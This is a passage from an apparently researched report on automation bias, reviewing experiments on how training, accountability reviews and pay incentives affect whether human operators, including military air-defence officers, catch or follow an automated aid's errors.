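Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. The order to check produced a smaller drop that could have been chance, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect. The explanation may have worked because students learned from it what a commission error looks like, which they could not learn from an order to check. They may also have inferred from it what the researchers were looking for. The test followed immediately, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

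Even the best-performing group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the contradicting evidence was on their screen. Explaining automation bias would add almost no time to a course that lasts weeks, and is worth including. But if a commander relied on it alone, operators would still follow many of the machine's mistakes.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction from the machine prompts the operator to look at something, while a silent machine gives no cue. The joystick task also demanded constant attention, as radio calls and reports do in a command post. Telling trainees to "stay alert" gives them nothing specific to do, so they may need a fixed routine, such as scanning the raw data every 30 seconds.

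Having a second person did not help either. The students acting as co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems, much as a second crew member on a ship has other work. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watch-keeping task as people working alone. A companion study at NASA also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

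Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka and colleagues' results support that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. But the group taught about the bias followed a third fewer wrong instructions than the group told only that it could check them. A reduction of that size could justify an armed force's spending on such a course.

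### Practice with a machine that fails

Seeing a machine fail in training can teach operators something that a warning doesn't. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its output by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. All of them learned that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail, when it missed two of the ten faults in their training.

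In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only received a warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. With only about a dozen students in each group, these percentages are imprecise, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The students who had experienced missed faults had also checked more readings during the quiet periods beforehand.

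The experienced group's advantage had disappeared by the time the aid missed another fault later in the session, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from training. At the airfield, however, the first failure the officer encounters might be a missile that the software never reports. The training is meant to give the officer that experience in a simulator instead.

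Practice with faults that the aid missed did not help students catch its wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The practice had taught students to watch for problems when the alarm was silent, but not to question the aid's diagnosis when the alarm sounded.

Seeing an aid fail in training also seems to make people check it more. In an experiment that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper published in 2006, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. But they did not check more during quiet periods, when the aid might have missed something. Bahner and colleagues describe the benefit of that training as more thorough checking, which does not necessarily mean fewer commission errors, because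 a trainee may look at more evidence and still accept the wrong answer.

In the 2008 experiment, students who checked more readings tended to make fewer errors, but checking did not always prevent them. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49%. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so a course that scored only the number of readings opened would have passed them.

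In 2016, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested a longer interval by training 45 people on a similar simulation and bringing them back a week later. Some had practised with a perfect aid, some with one that misdiagnosed faults, and some with one that missed them. Those who had practised with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they later encountered a wrong diagnosis. They may have concluded that the aid sometimes missed faults but that any diagnosis it gave could be trusted. The differences in trust that training had produced also faded during the test session.

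Besides checking too little or discounting contrary evidence, an operator may make a commission error by looking at the evidence without taking it in, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. An instructor can detect this by logging which readings a trainee opens and then asking what each one showed. A trainee who opened the altitude display but cannot recall whether the aircraft was climbing should practise saying the reading aloud.

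### Questioning the first explanation

Operators miss some errors even when they check, because they explain away whatever does not fit. In 1998, Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson described a course on this problem that was part of the US Navy's research after the Vincennes disaster. It taught officers to treat their assessment of a radar contact as a story, look for evidence that conflicted with it, and ask what they would have to assume to explain the conflict. If the assumptions became too far-fetched, they were to consider another story. They also had to plan for their chosen story being wrong.

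One exercise asked officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had told them their assessment was wrong, and to explain how that could be. The duty officer at the airfield thinks the descending track is a missile. If that is wrong, the track might be a jet with a dead transponder, so the officer can ask the tower whether a jet is due back and from which direction. Asking this does not require distrusting the software in general.

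Cohen, Freeman and Thompson tested the training with naval officers in simulated encounters with ambiguous contacts. The trained officers noticed more evidence that conflicted with an assessment and thought of more ways to explain it. In some scenarios, their conclusions were closer to those of an experienced officer. The officers resembled military operators far more than engineering students do, and the task was close to the real one.

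However, the tests measured how officers reasoned about ambiguous contacts, not how often they followed a machine's wrong recommendation. An officer who considers more explanations might catch more errors, but might also dismiss a correct warning. For example, when software correctly identifies a contact with no transponder reply as a missile, an officer could still decide it is a friendly jet by assuming a broken transponder, an early return and an unusually steep descent. Officers therefore need practice in abandoning reassuring explanations as well as alarming ones.

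The course also taught officers to stop and think only if they had time, a mistake would be serious, and something about the situation was unusual. This limit matters in air defence, where a crew that questions every track could fail to fire at a real missile.

### Teaching people to accept better help

A trainee who has spent a day watching a machine fail may leave the course too suspicious of machines. Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce studied people who refuse help from a machine that outperforms them. In their group's experiments, students looked briefly at photographs of terrain and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. A machine classified the same photographs. The students then chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the machine's. Most chose their own, even after learning that the machine had made far fewer errors.

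Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce distinguish two kinds of error. In an appraisal error, a person misjudges whether they or the machine is more accurate. In an intent error, the person knows the machine is more accurate but still refuses to rely on it. Showing people their own and the machine's scores corrects an appraisal error, but it cannot persuade someone who already knows the scores. In 2007, they concluded that training has to address both errors, and they combined feedback with scenarios about choosing whether to rely on the machine. In the military, an intent error might come from pride in a skill that took years to learn.

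Explaining a machine's failures can restore people's trust in it, but sometimes makes them trust it too much. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who watched an aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids, unless they learned why the aid might err. With an explanation, they relied on it more, even when that was unwarranted. Trainees should therefore learn the conditions under which a system fails, so that they can recognise them on duty. For example, an officer who has learned that the software confuses some descending jets with missiles if the transponder is silent will know when to check its output. A vague warning that it has trouble with unusual targets would mainly give the officer a reason to excuse its errors.

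Instructors also have to choose which score to show. Suppose the machine makes 200 recommendations in an exercise, 10 of them wrong, and a trainee overrides 20, including 4 of the wrong ones. The trainee has rejected 16 right recommendations and followed 6 wrong ones, and so was right 89% of the time, while the machine alone would have been right 95% of the time. An instructor who compared accuracy would tell the trainee to defer more. But if rejecting right advice does harm R and following wrong advice does nine times as much, the trainee's errors did 70R of harm, while accepting everything would have done 90R. If the two errors were equally harmful, the trainee's errors would have done 22R of harm, compared with 10R from accepting everything.

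The debriefing should therefore show the trainee's catch rate, false rejection rate and total cost. It should also include cases in which the machine was right despite looking wrong. Without them, trainees could score well in an exercise by rejecting everything that seemed odd.

### Choosing what goes into a course

The simplest training choice is whether to teach operators the task by hand before introducing the aid. Bahner and colleagues did this with all their students, giving them a four-hour session on finding and managing faults manually. They did not test this against another order, but an operator who has never learned the unaided task has little basis for judging advice. Horowitz and Kahn's survey offers weak support for teaching the manual task first. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more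 than 25% for those who got none right.

#### Which failures

The evidence is strongest for varying the failures that trainees experience. Bahner and colleagues recommend including failures of every function the automation performs, because practice with missed alarms did not help with wrong diagnoses. For the airfield battery, this means exercises in which the software fails to report a missile, labels a friendly jet as a missile, or labels a missile as a friendly jet. The course should also include radar faults, which only a separate source such as the tower can expose.

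Rehearsing past accidents prepares operators for only some machine errors, as Hawley found with Patriot crews. Instructors can leave some types of failure out of the lessons and include them in the final test. If trainees catch the errors they practised but miss the new ones, the course has taught them to recognise only particular accidents.

#### How often the machine should fail

No experiment described here compared different failure rates in training. Bahner and colleagues used two failures in ten faults, which was enough to produce an effect. A far lower rate would give trainees few errors to practise on.

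But training with a high error rate can make operators too suspicious. Suppose trainees practise with software that is wrong 20% of the time, then go on duty with software that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose also that following wrong advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice, and that the trainees' sensitivity, or d′, is 1.5. The best standard of evidence for rejecting advice is then a likelihood ratio of 0.44 in the simulator and 11 on duty. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 recommendations on duty, 10 of them wrong.

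| Standard the operator applies | Errors caught, out of 10 | Right advice rejected, out of 990 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's (0.44) | 9 | 413 | 422R |
| The best one for duty (11) | 2 | 9 | 82R |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 90R |

Operators who kept the standard they learned in the simulator would catch nearly every error but still do more than four times as much harm as operators who accepted everything unread. Real operators would probably adjust, but experiments on costs and error rates suggest they would not adjust enough. A course can reduce the danger by telling trainees that the machine fails unusually often in the simulator and by ending with a long exercise at close to the error rate expected in service. It should also tell trainees the expected rate, since similar information helped the students in Botzer and colleagues' study.

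The table also shows that, under these assumptions, even well-trained operators can add little to very accurate software. The best standard for duty lowers the total cost by only 8R compared with accepting everything. Raising d′ from 1.5 to 2.5, by teaching better checks or providing another sensor, would reduce the total cost to about 48R.

#### How much time pressure

The experiments provide little evidence on whether a habit learned slowly persists in an emergency. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often on difficult aircraft, but the difficulty came from hidden features as well as from shorter deadlines. Bahner and colleagues' students dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes, which is much slower than the pace of an air raid.

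Training can sensibly start without a deadline, so that trainees learn to do each check correctly, and then shorten the time to what they would have on duty. Suppose the duty officer needs 20 seconds to read the raw radar return, 5 to query the transponder and 30 to telephone the tower. The officer can do all three in a minute. With only 35 seconds, the officer should skip the raw return and use the two separate sources, the transponder and the tower. Trainees need to practise this shorter sequence, or they may start with whichever check is nearest to hand and run out of time.

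Instructors should record what share of machine errors trainees catch under each time limit. If trainees catch most errors with 60 seconds and almost none with 20, a post that gives operators only 20 seconds needs a different procedure or better equipment.

#### When to refresh

Skitka and colleagues tested students straight after instruction, Bahner and colleagues did so later the same day, and Sauer and colleagues left a gap of a week. These gaps are all short compared with a deployment, so the experiments don't show whether the effects of training last through six months of accurate recommendations.

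Manzey and colleagues found that machine failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of good performance did. A short refresher containing a few failures might therefore offset weeks of smooth operation, although their experiment covered hours of use, not months. Planting errors during ordinary duty is another way to remind operators that the machine can fail.

An armed force could find the right interval between refresher courses by randomly dividing graduates into three groups and retesting one group after one month, another after three and the last after six. Each retest would use unfamiliar failures and include plenty of correct advice, to measure both how often operators catch errors and how often they reject good advice. Each person should be retested only once, because the retest is itself a refresher. The force should also retrain crews after a major software update,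 since the new version may fail in ways the crew has not seen.

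## Making operators answer for their decisions

Training gives operators the skill to check a machine, but months of correct recommendations leave them with little reason to use that skill. An armed force could give them a reason by telling them that they will have to explain their decisions afterwards, which psychologists call accountability. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions, from responsibility, an obligation such as guarding the airfield. A reviewer can judge how the operator reached a decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability).

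### What the students had to answer for

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulation with an imperfect aid. Some expected to have to justify their overall performance, and others their accuracy, their response times or how well they tracked a moving target. A control group did not expect to justify anything.

Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to answer for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors, probably because a student who expects questions about speed gains nothing by pausing to compare the aid with a gauge. A unit that asks crews to account for engagement times or the number of targets is therefore using a kind of accountability that did not help the students.

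Omission errors fell, whereas the same group's lesson on automation bias reduced only commission errors. Expecting an interview may keep people looking at the gauges even when the aid gives no alert.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

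The effect may be missing because airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's announcement adds little. The same may be true of military operators. Simulator studies with working pilots also tend to be small, so they may have missed a real effect. With a dozen pilots in each group, an experiment would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 60% to 30%.

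The link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which pilots felt accountable. Suppose half of all pilots are careful by temperament. Careful pilots make an error 20% of the time, and 80% of them say they feel accountable. The rest make an error 60% of the time, and 20% of them say they feel accountable. Pilots who report feeling accountable would then have an error rate of 28%, compared with 52% for the others, even if the feeling itself changed nothing. Pilots may also be more likely to say they felt accountable after flying well. The researchers found the pattern in a post hoc analysis, which makes a chance result more likely.

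Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same link between feeling accountable and checking in both students and pilots. This makes the link less likely to be due to chance, but people who feel accountable may also be more careful by temperament.

How accountable people say they feel may also be a poor guide to what they do. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. No authority figure was present during the game, which is an encouraging sign that accountability could work on a night shift with no senior officer in the room. However, Wilkins tested 11 measures on a small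 sample and calls the results inconclusive.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. An officer could sincerely tell a reviewer that the radar return had looked like a missile when it had not. Reviewers therefore need a log of what was on the screen and which displays the operator opened.

### A combat task and a hiring task

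The experiment closest to a military task is Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In it, 52 undergraduates performed simulated combat identification with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

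The result suggests that accountability can help people make up for a poor aid. It is less clear whether accountability would help with a good one, since an aid that is right only 60% of the time gives people frequent reasons to check. The reported errors also count following wrong advice and rejecting right advice together, so they do not show whether accountability made the students more skilled or only more suspicious.

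Reminding people that they are responsible may do less than making them expect to explain their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group was given general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told about their own responsibility for the decision. Half of the participants saw highly aggregated data, and the rest saw less aggregated data. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* gives the sample size as 93, or about 31 people for each kind of information.

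The warning about errors increased checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this too is a correlation. The warning may have worked because it gave people something to look for. A sentence in a manual stating that operators remain responsible for every engagement resembles the reminder that failed. It gives them nothing specific to check and no indication that they will have to explain their decisions.

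### When people think harder and when they seek cover

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded from a large body of experiments that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps most when people learn, before they make a decision, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know and who cares about their reasoning. They then cannot simply say what the audience wants to hear, so the safest preparation is to consider the evidence from several sides.

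A chain of command seldom meets these conditions without deliberate effort.

#### An audience with known views

The duty officer at the airfield usually knows what the commander wants. If the commander has praised fast engagements and promoted the new software, the easiest decision to defend is the one the software recommends.

In an experiment reported in *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward for matching the true scores. Half of the women also learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer badly. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's view gave harsher ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate than that of participants who were not accountable or did not know the view.

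Professionals do this too. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, also note that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions. An operator who believes that headquarters trusts the software could become more deferential to it as headquarters asks for explanations more often.

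A commander can reduce this danger by sending decisions to reviewers from outside the unit who are chosen at random after each shift. The officer would then know how the reviewers will judge a decision but not which answer they favour. The officer could still guess some of their views, because reviewers in the same service are under the same orders to adopt AI. The commander can also withhold any opinion on a doubtful track until the officer has reported what the evidence shows.

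#### A judgment of process

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and estimate probabilities more accurately. Under outcome accountability, people are expected to be right but get no guidance on how, and the added stress may make their thinking rigid. Outcome accountability is also unfair in air defence, where many sound overrides turn out badly because the override threshold is low.

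Outcome accountability also weakens as software improves, for the same reason that liability does. Suppose an officer who follows wrong advice faces a penalty of 20, and a check reveals half of the software's errors. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, checking a recommendation reduces the officer's expected penalty by 0.05 × 0.5 × 20, or 0.5. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the reduction is only 0.01. Suppose instead that headquarters reviews a random tenth of all decisions and imposes a penalty of 5 when an officer skipped an available check. Checking then reduces the expected penalty by 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, however rarely the software is wrong.

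Process accountability can reward people for going through the motions. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of the experiments did not know which procedures the evaluators preferred, so they had to find a method that almost anyone would accept. In an organisation, people know the approved procedure, and following it may protect them even if it is a bad one. For example, an officer who knows that reviewers count sources could open three displays without reading them.

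Process accountability does not suit every task either. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that called for an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis. An experienced analyst's sense that a track "looks wrong" may be such an impression, and an analyst held to a strict checklist could learn to ignore it. But in another experiment they cite, outcome accountability led people to make less use of a rule that the experimenters had explained to them. An operator who must answer for accuracy might try to outdo accurate software and reject more of its correct advice.

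#### Notice beforehand

Operators need to know before the shift that someone may ask them to explain any of their decisions, including approvals. An inquiry after an aircraft crash comes too late to improve the decision that caused it, and by then those involved have strong reasons to defend what they did.

Announcing reviews at the start of each shift takes almost no effort, but operators might stop noticing the announcement. Most accountability experiments are short, as Wilkins notes, and nobody knows how long the effects last. Operators who never hear from a reviewer will probably learn to disregard the announcement, so a unit has to carry out enough reviews to make it credible.

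### Blaming the nearest person

A strong objection to making operators accountable is that they may have to answer for failures they could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

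One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Starting the pumps had been the correct response, and after the operators overrode it, more than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

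News reports blamed human error. Elish argues that, although the operators made the accident worse, blaming them hid the part played by people with more control over the conditions. Designers had built a control room that did not show operators what they needed to know. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had workers test valves in a way that saved time and money. Punishing the operators would not have corrected these problems.

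Elish's argument applies to air defence. If the inquiry into the Tornado's loss had blamed only the Patriot crew, the next crew could have faced the same faulty missile definition and lacked the same equipment. Holding operators accountable in such a case also does little to encourage checking, because they cannot avoid blame by making a check that their post isn't equipped for.

### Why operators still need to answer for something

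Removing blame altogether creates a different problem, because operators who believe that the machine has taken over responsibility for a decision have less reason to check it. In Skitka's first experiment for NASA, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for parts of the task tended to make more errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, and the latter is strong for a study of behaviour. But only 39 students provided the data, and they answered the questions after finishing the task, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may have agreed as a way of explaining their behaviour.

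System design can encourage the same belief. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which focuses on military uses, Cummings warns that accountability may erode if a system weakens its users' sense of moral agency. A screen that displays "target validated" before anyone has looked at the target could have this effect, because it presents the operator's approval as a formality.

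The two arguments are compatible if each person answers for what they could control. The duty officer can answer for not telephoning the tower when there was time and a working telephone. The commander has to answer for a post with no telephone or a workload that leaves ten seconds per track, and the developer for software that misclassifies a descending jet as a missile. Elish objects to misplaced responsibility, which is a reason to record both what the operator did and what the operator could not do.

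Dividing responsibility this way requires someone to establish what evidence was available and whether the officer looked at it. A review that records only "followed wrong advice" cannot distinguish the weak form of automation bias from the strong form, as Jovchevski and colleagues define them.

### A review form that judges the process

The form below is an example for the airfield battery. The officer completes it after the shift for a few decisions that headquarters selects at random. Headquarters has to select approvals and overrides at the same rate, so that approval does not become the easier choice. If an officer handles 200 recommendations and headquarters selects 5% of them, the officer completes ten forms, which takes 40 minutes at four minutes each. Headquarters could select fewer on busy nights, as long as officers cannot predict which decisions it will choose.

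The log fills in the recommendation, the times and the displays the officer opened, so the form does not depend on memory. In this example, the software identified a track as a cruise missile and recommended engaging it, and the officer held fire.

| Question | Sample answer | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| What did the software recommend, and how long did you have? | Engage, cruise missile. About 60 seconds. | Which checks the time allowed |
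| What did you check, and what did each source show? | Transponder: no reply. Tower: one jet due back from the north-east. I did not open the raw radar return. | Whether the officer used separate sources and read them correctly |
| What conflicted with the recommendation? | The tower expected a jet on the same bearing. | Whether the officer noticed the conflicts recorded in the log |
| What conflicted with your own decision? | The silent transponder and the steep descent. | Whether the officer considered evidence for the other side |
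| How likely did you think it was that the software was wrong? | About 50%. | Whether the estimate fits the evidence, and whether it is above the override threshold |
| Why did you accept or reject the recommendation? | A jet with a broken transponder would explain everything I saw. | Whether the reason follows from the evidence |
| What could you not check, and why? | I could not call the pilot, because we have no radio on that frequency. | Who has to fix this, and by when |

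The reviewer should first see only the evidence and the checks, and decide whether the checks were adequate. The reviewer should then see the operator's decision and reasons, and finally the outcome. If the reviewer knew from the start that the track was a missile, a 50% estimate might look foolish. But with a threshold of 10%, holding fire was the right decision given that estimate, even if the missile then hit the airfield.

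The question about probability lets an experienced officer report a hunch, which may justify a high estimate even if the officer cannot fully explain it. Reviewers can test such estimates over time. If an officer writes "20%" for 50 recommendations and later evidence shows that about 10 of them were wrong, reviewers have reason to trust the officer's hunches.

The wording of a request for an explanation affects how people respond. Patil and colleagues describe how asking people to help others understand a view, instead of demanding that they "justify" or "defend" it, turns an interrogation into an inquiry. An officer who expects an interrogation has a reason to write as little as possible, and will probably leave out doubts about a decision that turned out well.

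No one has tested this form on military crews. An armed force could do so by randomly assigning half of its crews to use it and comparing both groups' catch rates and false rejection rates in the same simulated raid. The force should also compare how long each group takes to engage real missiles, because officers who expect to explain themselves may wait too long for more evidence.

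## Rewarding correct overrides

Operators who expect a review have a reason to check the machine, but mainly to avoid criticism. A reward would let them gain from finding its mistakes. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea most directly in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They worked out when a sensible person would benefit from accepting an AI's answer, then paid 180 online workers in three ways and recorded how often the workers accepted the AI's answers.

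### Why a sensible person might defer

Suppose a person can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A right answer earns them g and a wrong one costs them l, whoever produced it. Working out an answer also costs them k in time and effort. Let A be the chance that the AI is right, and H the chance that the person is right after making the effort. The expected results are:

accepting: A × g − (1 − A) × l

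solving: H × g − (1 − H) × l − k

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

A ≥ H − k/(g + l).

The sum g + l is the person's stake in the answer, meaning how much better off they are if they are right than if they are wrong. Because working out the answer themselves always takes effort, the person will sometimes accept advice from a machine less accurate than they are.

Suppose the duty officer at the airfield classifies a certain kind of track correctly 85% of the time after checking it, while the software is right 80% of the time. The officer gains 4 points for a right decision, loses 6 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for checking. Accepting the software's advice brings an expected 2.0 points, and checking brings only 1.5. The officer does best to accept advice from any software that is right at least 75% of the time, which is 85% minus 1/10 (the 1 point lost by checking, divided by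 the 10-point gap between a right and a wrong decision). The officer therefore defers, despite knowing both accuracy figures and reasoning correctly.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, b, for a correct answer that the person worked out independently. The rule for accepting then becomes

A ≥ H + (b × H − k)/(g + l).

The distortion disappears when b equals k/H. For the duty officer, k/H is about 1.18, which moves the cut-off from 75% to 85%. A bonus of 3 would move the cut-off just past 100%, and the officer would then gain by ignoring the software even if it never made a mistake.

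Under the formula, changes other than a bonus can also raise the cut-off. If a direct line to the tower cut the cost of checking from 1 to 0.2, the cut-off would rise to 83%. Raising the officer's stake from 10 to 50 would have the same effect, but it would mean much heavier consequences for mistakes.

In the model, effort burdens only the worker. But in an air raid, an officer who spends longer on one track has less time for the next, so some of the deference that Holstein and colleagues call over-reliance may serve the mission. People in the model must also choose between the machine's judgment and their own, whereas an officer who telephones the tower can still take the software's classification into account.

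### What 180 workers did for a bonus

In the experiment, participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. They saw each photograph with the AI's answer and confidence level. They could accept the answer or press a button to classify the image themselves on a screen that showed the 16 categories without the AI's advice.

Holstein and colleagues chose ten images on which the AI was right and people usually struggled, ten on which the AI was wrong and people usually did well, and ten on which the two performed about equally. They assigned 60 people to each pay scheme. The most anyone could earn from their answers was £1.80 under every scheme.

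| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving correctly | None | 3p on every image | 6p if the AI's confidence was below 50% |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
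| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. The overall acceptance rates exaggerate the change somewhat, because the researchers gave extra weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted. The simple average across the three kinds of image fell from 48% without a bonus to 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

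The experiment gives strong evidence that a bonus changes how often people defer, but only weak evidence that it makes their decisions more accurate. Holstein and colleagues report even one-point differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but their test statistics are about ten times what groups of 60 would normally produce for differences of that size. This suggests that the test counted the statistical weights as extra participants. On images where people were better, accuracy was 7.4 points higher with the targeted bonus. By the usual calculation, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the bonus had no effect.

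The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Those offered it found the task more mentally demanding than people without a bonus did, and they completed 7% fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the flat one. The most accurate group may therefore not be the safest if every unexamined radar track is a danger.

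### Copying the machine to collect the bonus

Participants could collect the bonus without doing any independent work by looking at the AI's answer, pressing the button to solve the image themselves, and then entering the same answer. Under the flat bonus, this raised the pay for a correct answer from 3p to 6p. The rate of solving an image and giving the AI's answer was 45.4% with the flat bonus, 31.8% with the targeted one and 17.3% with none. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but participants also described doing it for the money. One wrote that they would tend to solve the task themselves "in order to receive the bonus", even if the AI was correct.

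Copying helps explain why accuracy rose on the ten images where the AI was better, even though acceptance of its advice fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the flat bonus. The AI was right about all ten, so every correct answer matched its advice. The averages imply that people who chose to solve these images were right roughly 30% of the time without a bonus and 77% of the time with the flat one. Many people who agreed with the AI probably responded to the bonus by choosing to solve the image and then giving the AI's answer, since they can hardly have become that much better at reading distorted photographs.

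The targeted bonus also reduced acceptance on these images, to 52.3%. The bonus depended on the AI's confidence, which is an imperfect guide to whether a person will do better. Some of the AI's low-confidence answers were right, and the bonus encouraged people to reject those too. Participants responded to the incentive, accepting 10.1% of answers when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it was not.

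A military version could prevent operators from copying the software's recommendation by hiding it until they have recorded their own judgment. If there is no time for that, paying only for answers that differ from the machine's would also stop copying, but it would reward disagreement for its own sake.

### Other experiments with pay

Paying people to be accurate can make them defer more to an algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with or without an algorithm's help. People whose pay depended on their performance put in more effort and relied more on the algorithm than people on fixed pay. Relying on it more was sensible because it was far better at the task than they were. An early summary of the study reported that performance pay also improved performance, but the fuller analysis found that it didn't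 reliably reduce errors among people who had the algorithm's advice.

Greiner and colleagues contrast their results with experiments by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and Ashton in 1990, in which financial incentives led people to rely less on a useful algorithm. Those participants seem to have put their extra effort into their own judgment, which did not help. Paying for accuracy therefore has no fixed effect on overriding. It makes people try harder, but they may put that effort into following the machine, checking it or trying to outperform it.

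Other studies disagree about whether pay helps people resist bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people playing for money asked for AI advice less often and were more likely to override it when they had it, which improved their accuracy. But they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) framed performance pay as money that participants could lose, and found that this improved decisions made with AI advice. A career penalty is also a loss, but an officer may fear a larger one for overriding the machine than for following it.

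*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found no benefit from an accuracy bonus. Raters who had search results and evidence from an AI were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance either. The researchers ran the bonus version with AI help a week later, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, people followed AI advice too readily even though their mistakes cost them money.

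#### Recruiters with a good machine and a worse one

Professionals paid by the hour are closer to military operators than online workers are. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters at an average of $40.25 an hour to judge 44 job applications each, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before he began scoring them.

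| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recruiter's accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters were offered the same bonus whichever AI they used, but those with the 85% accurate AI spent about a third less time on each application than those with the less accurate one. Dell'Acqua concludes that people can perform worse with a better machine because they stop paying attention. He suggests that stronger incentives might help, but he did not vary the bonus. An accuracy bonus tends to lose its effect as software improves, and planted errors are meant to solve this problem.

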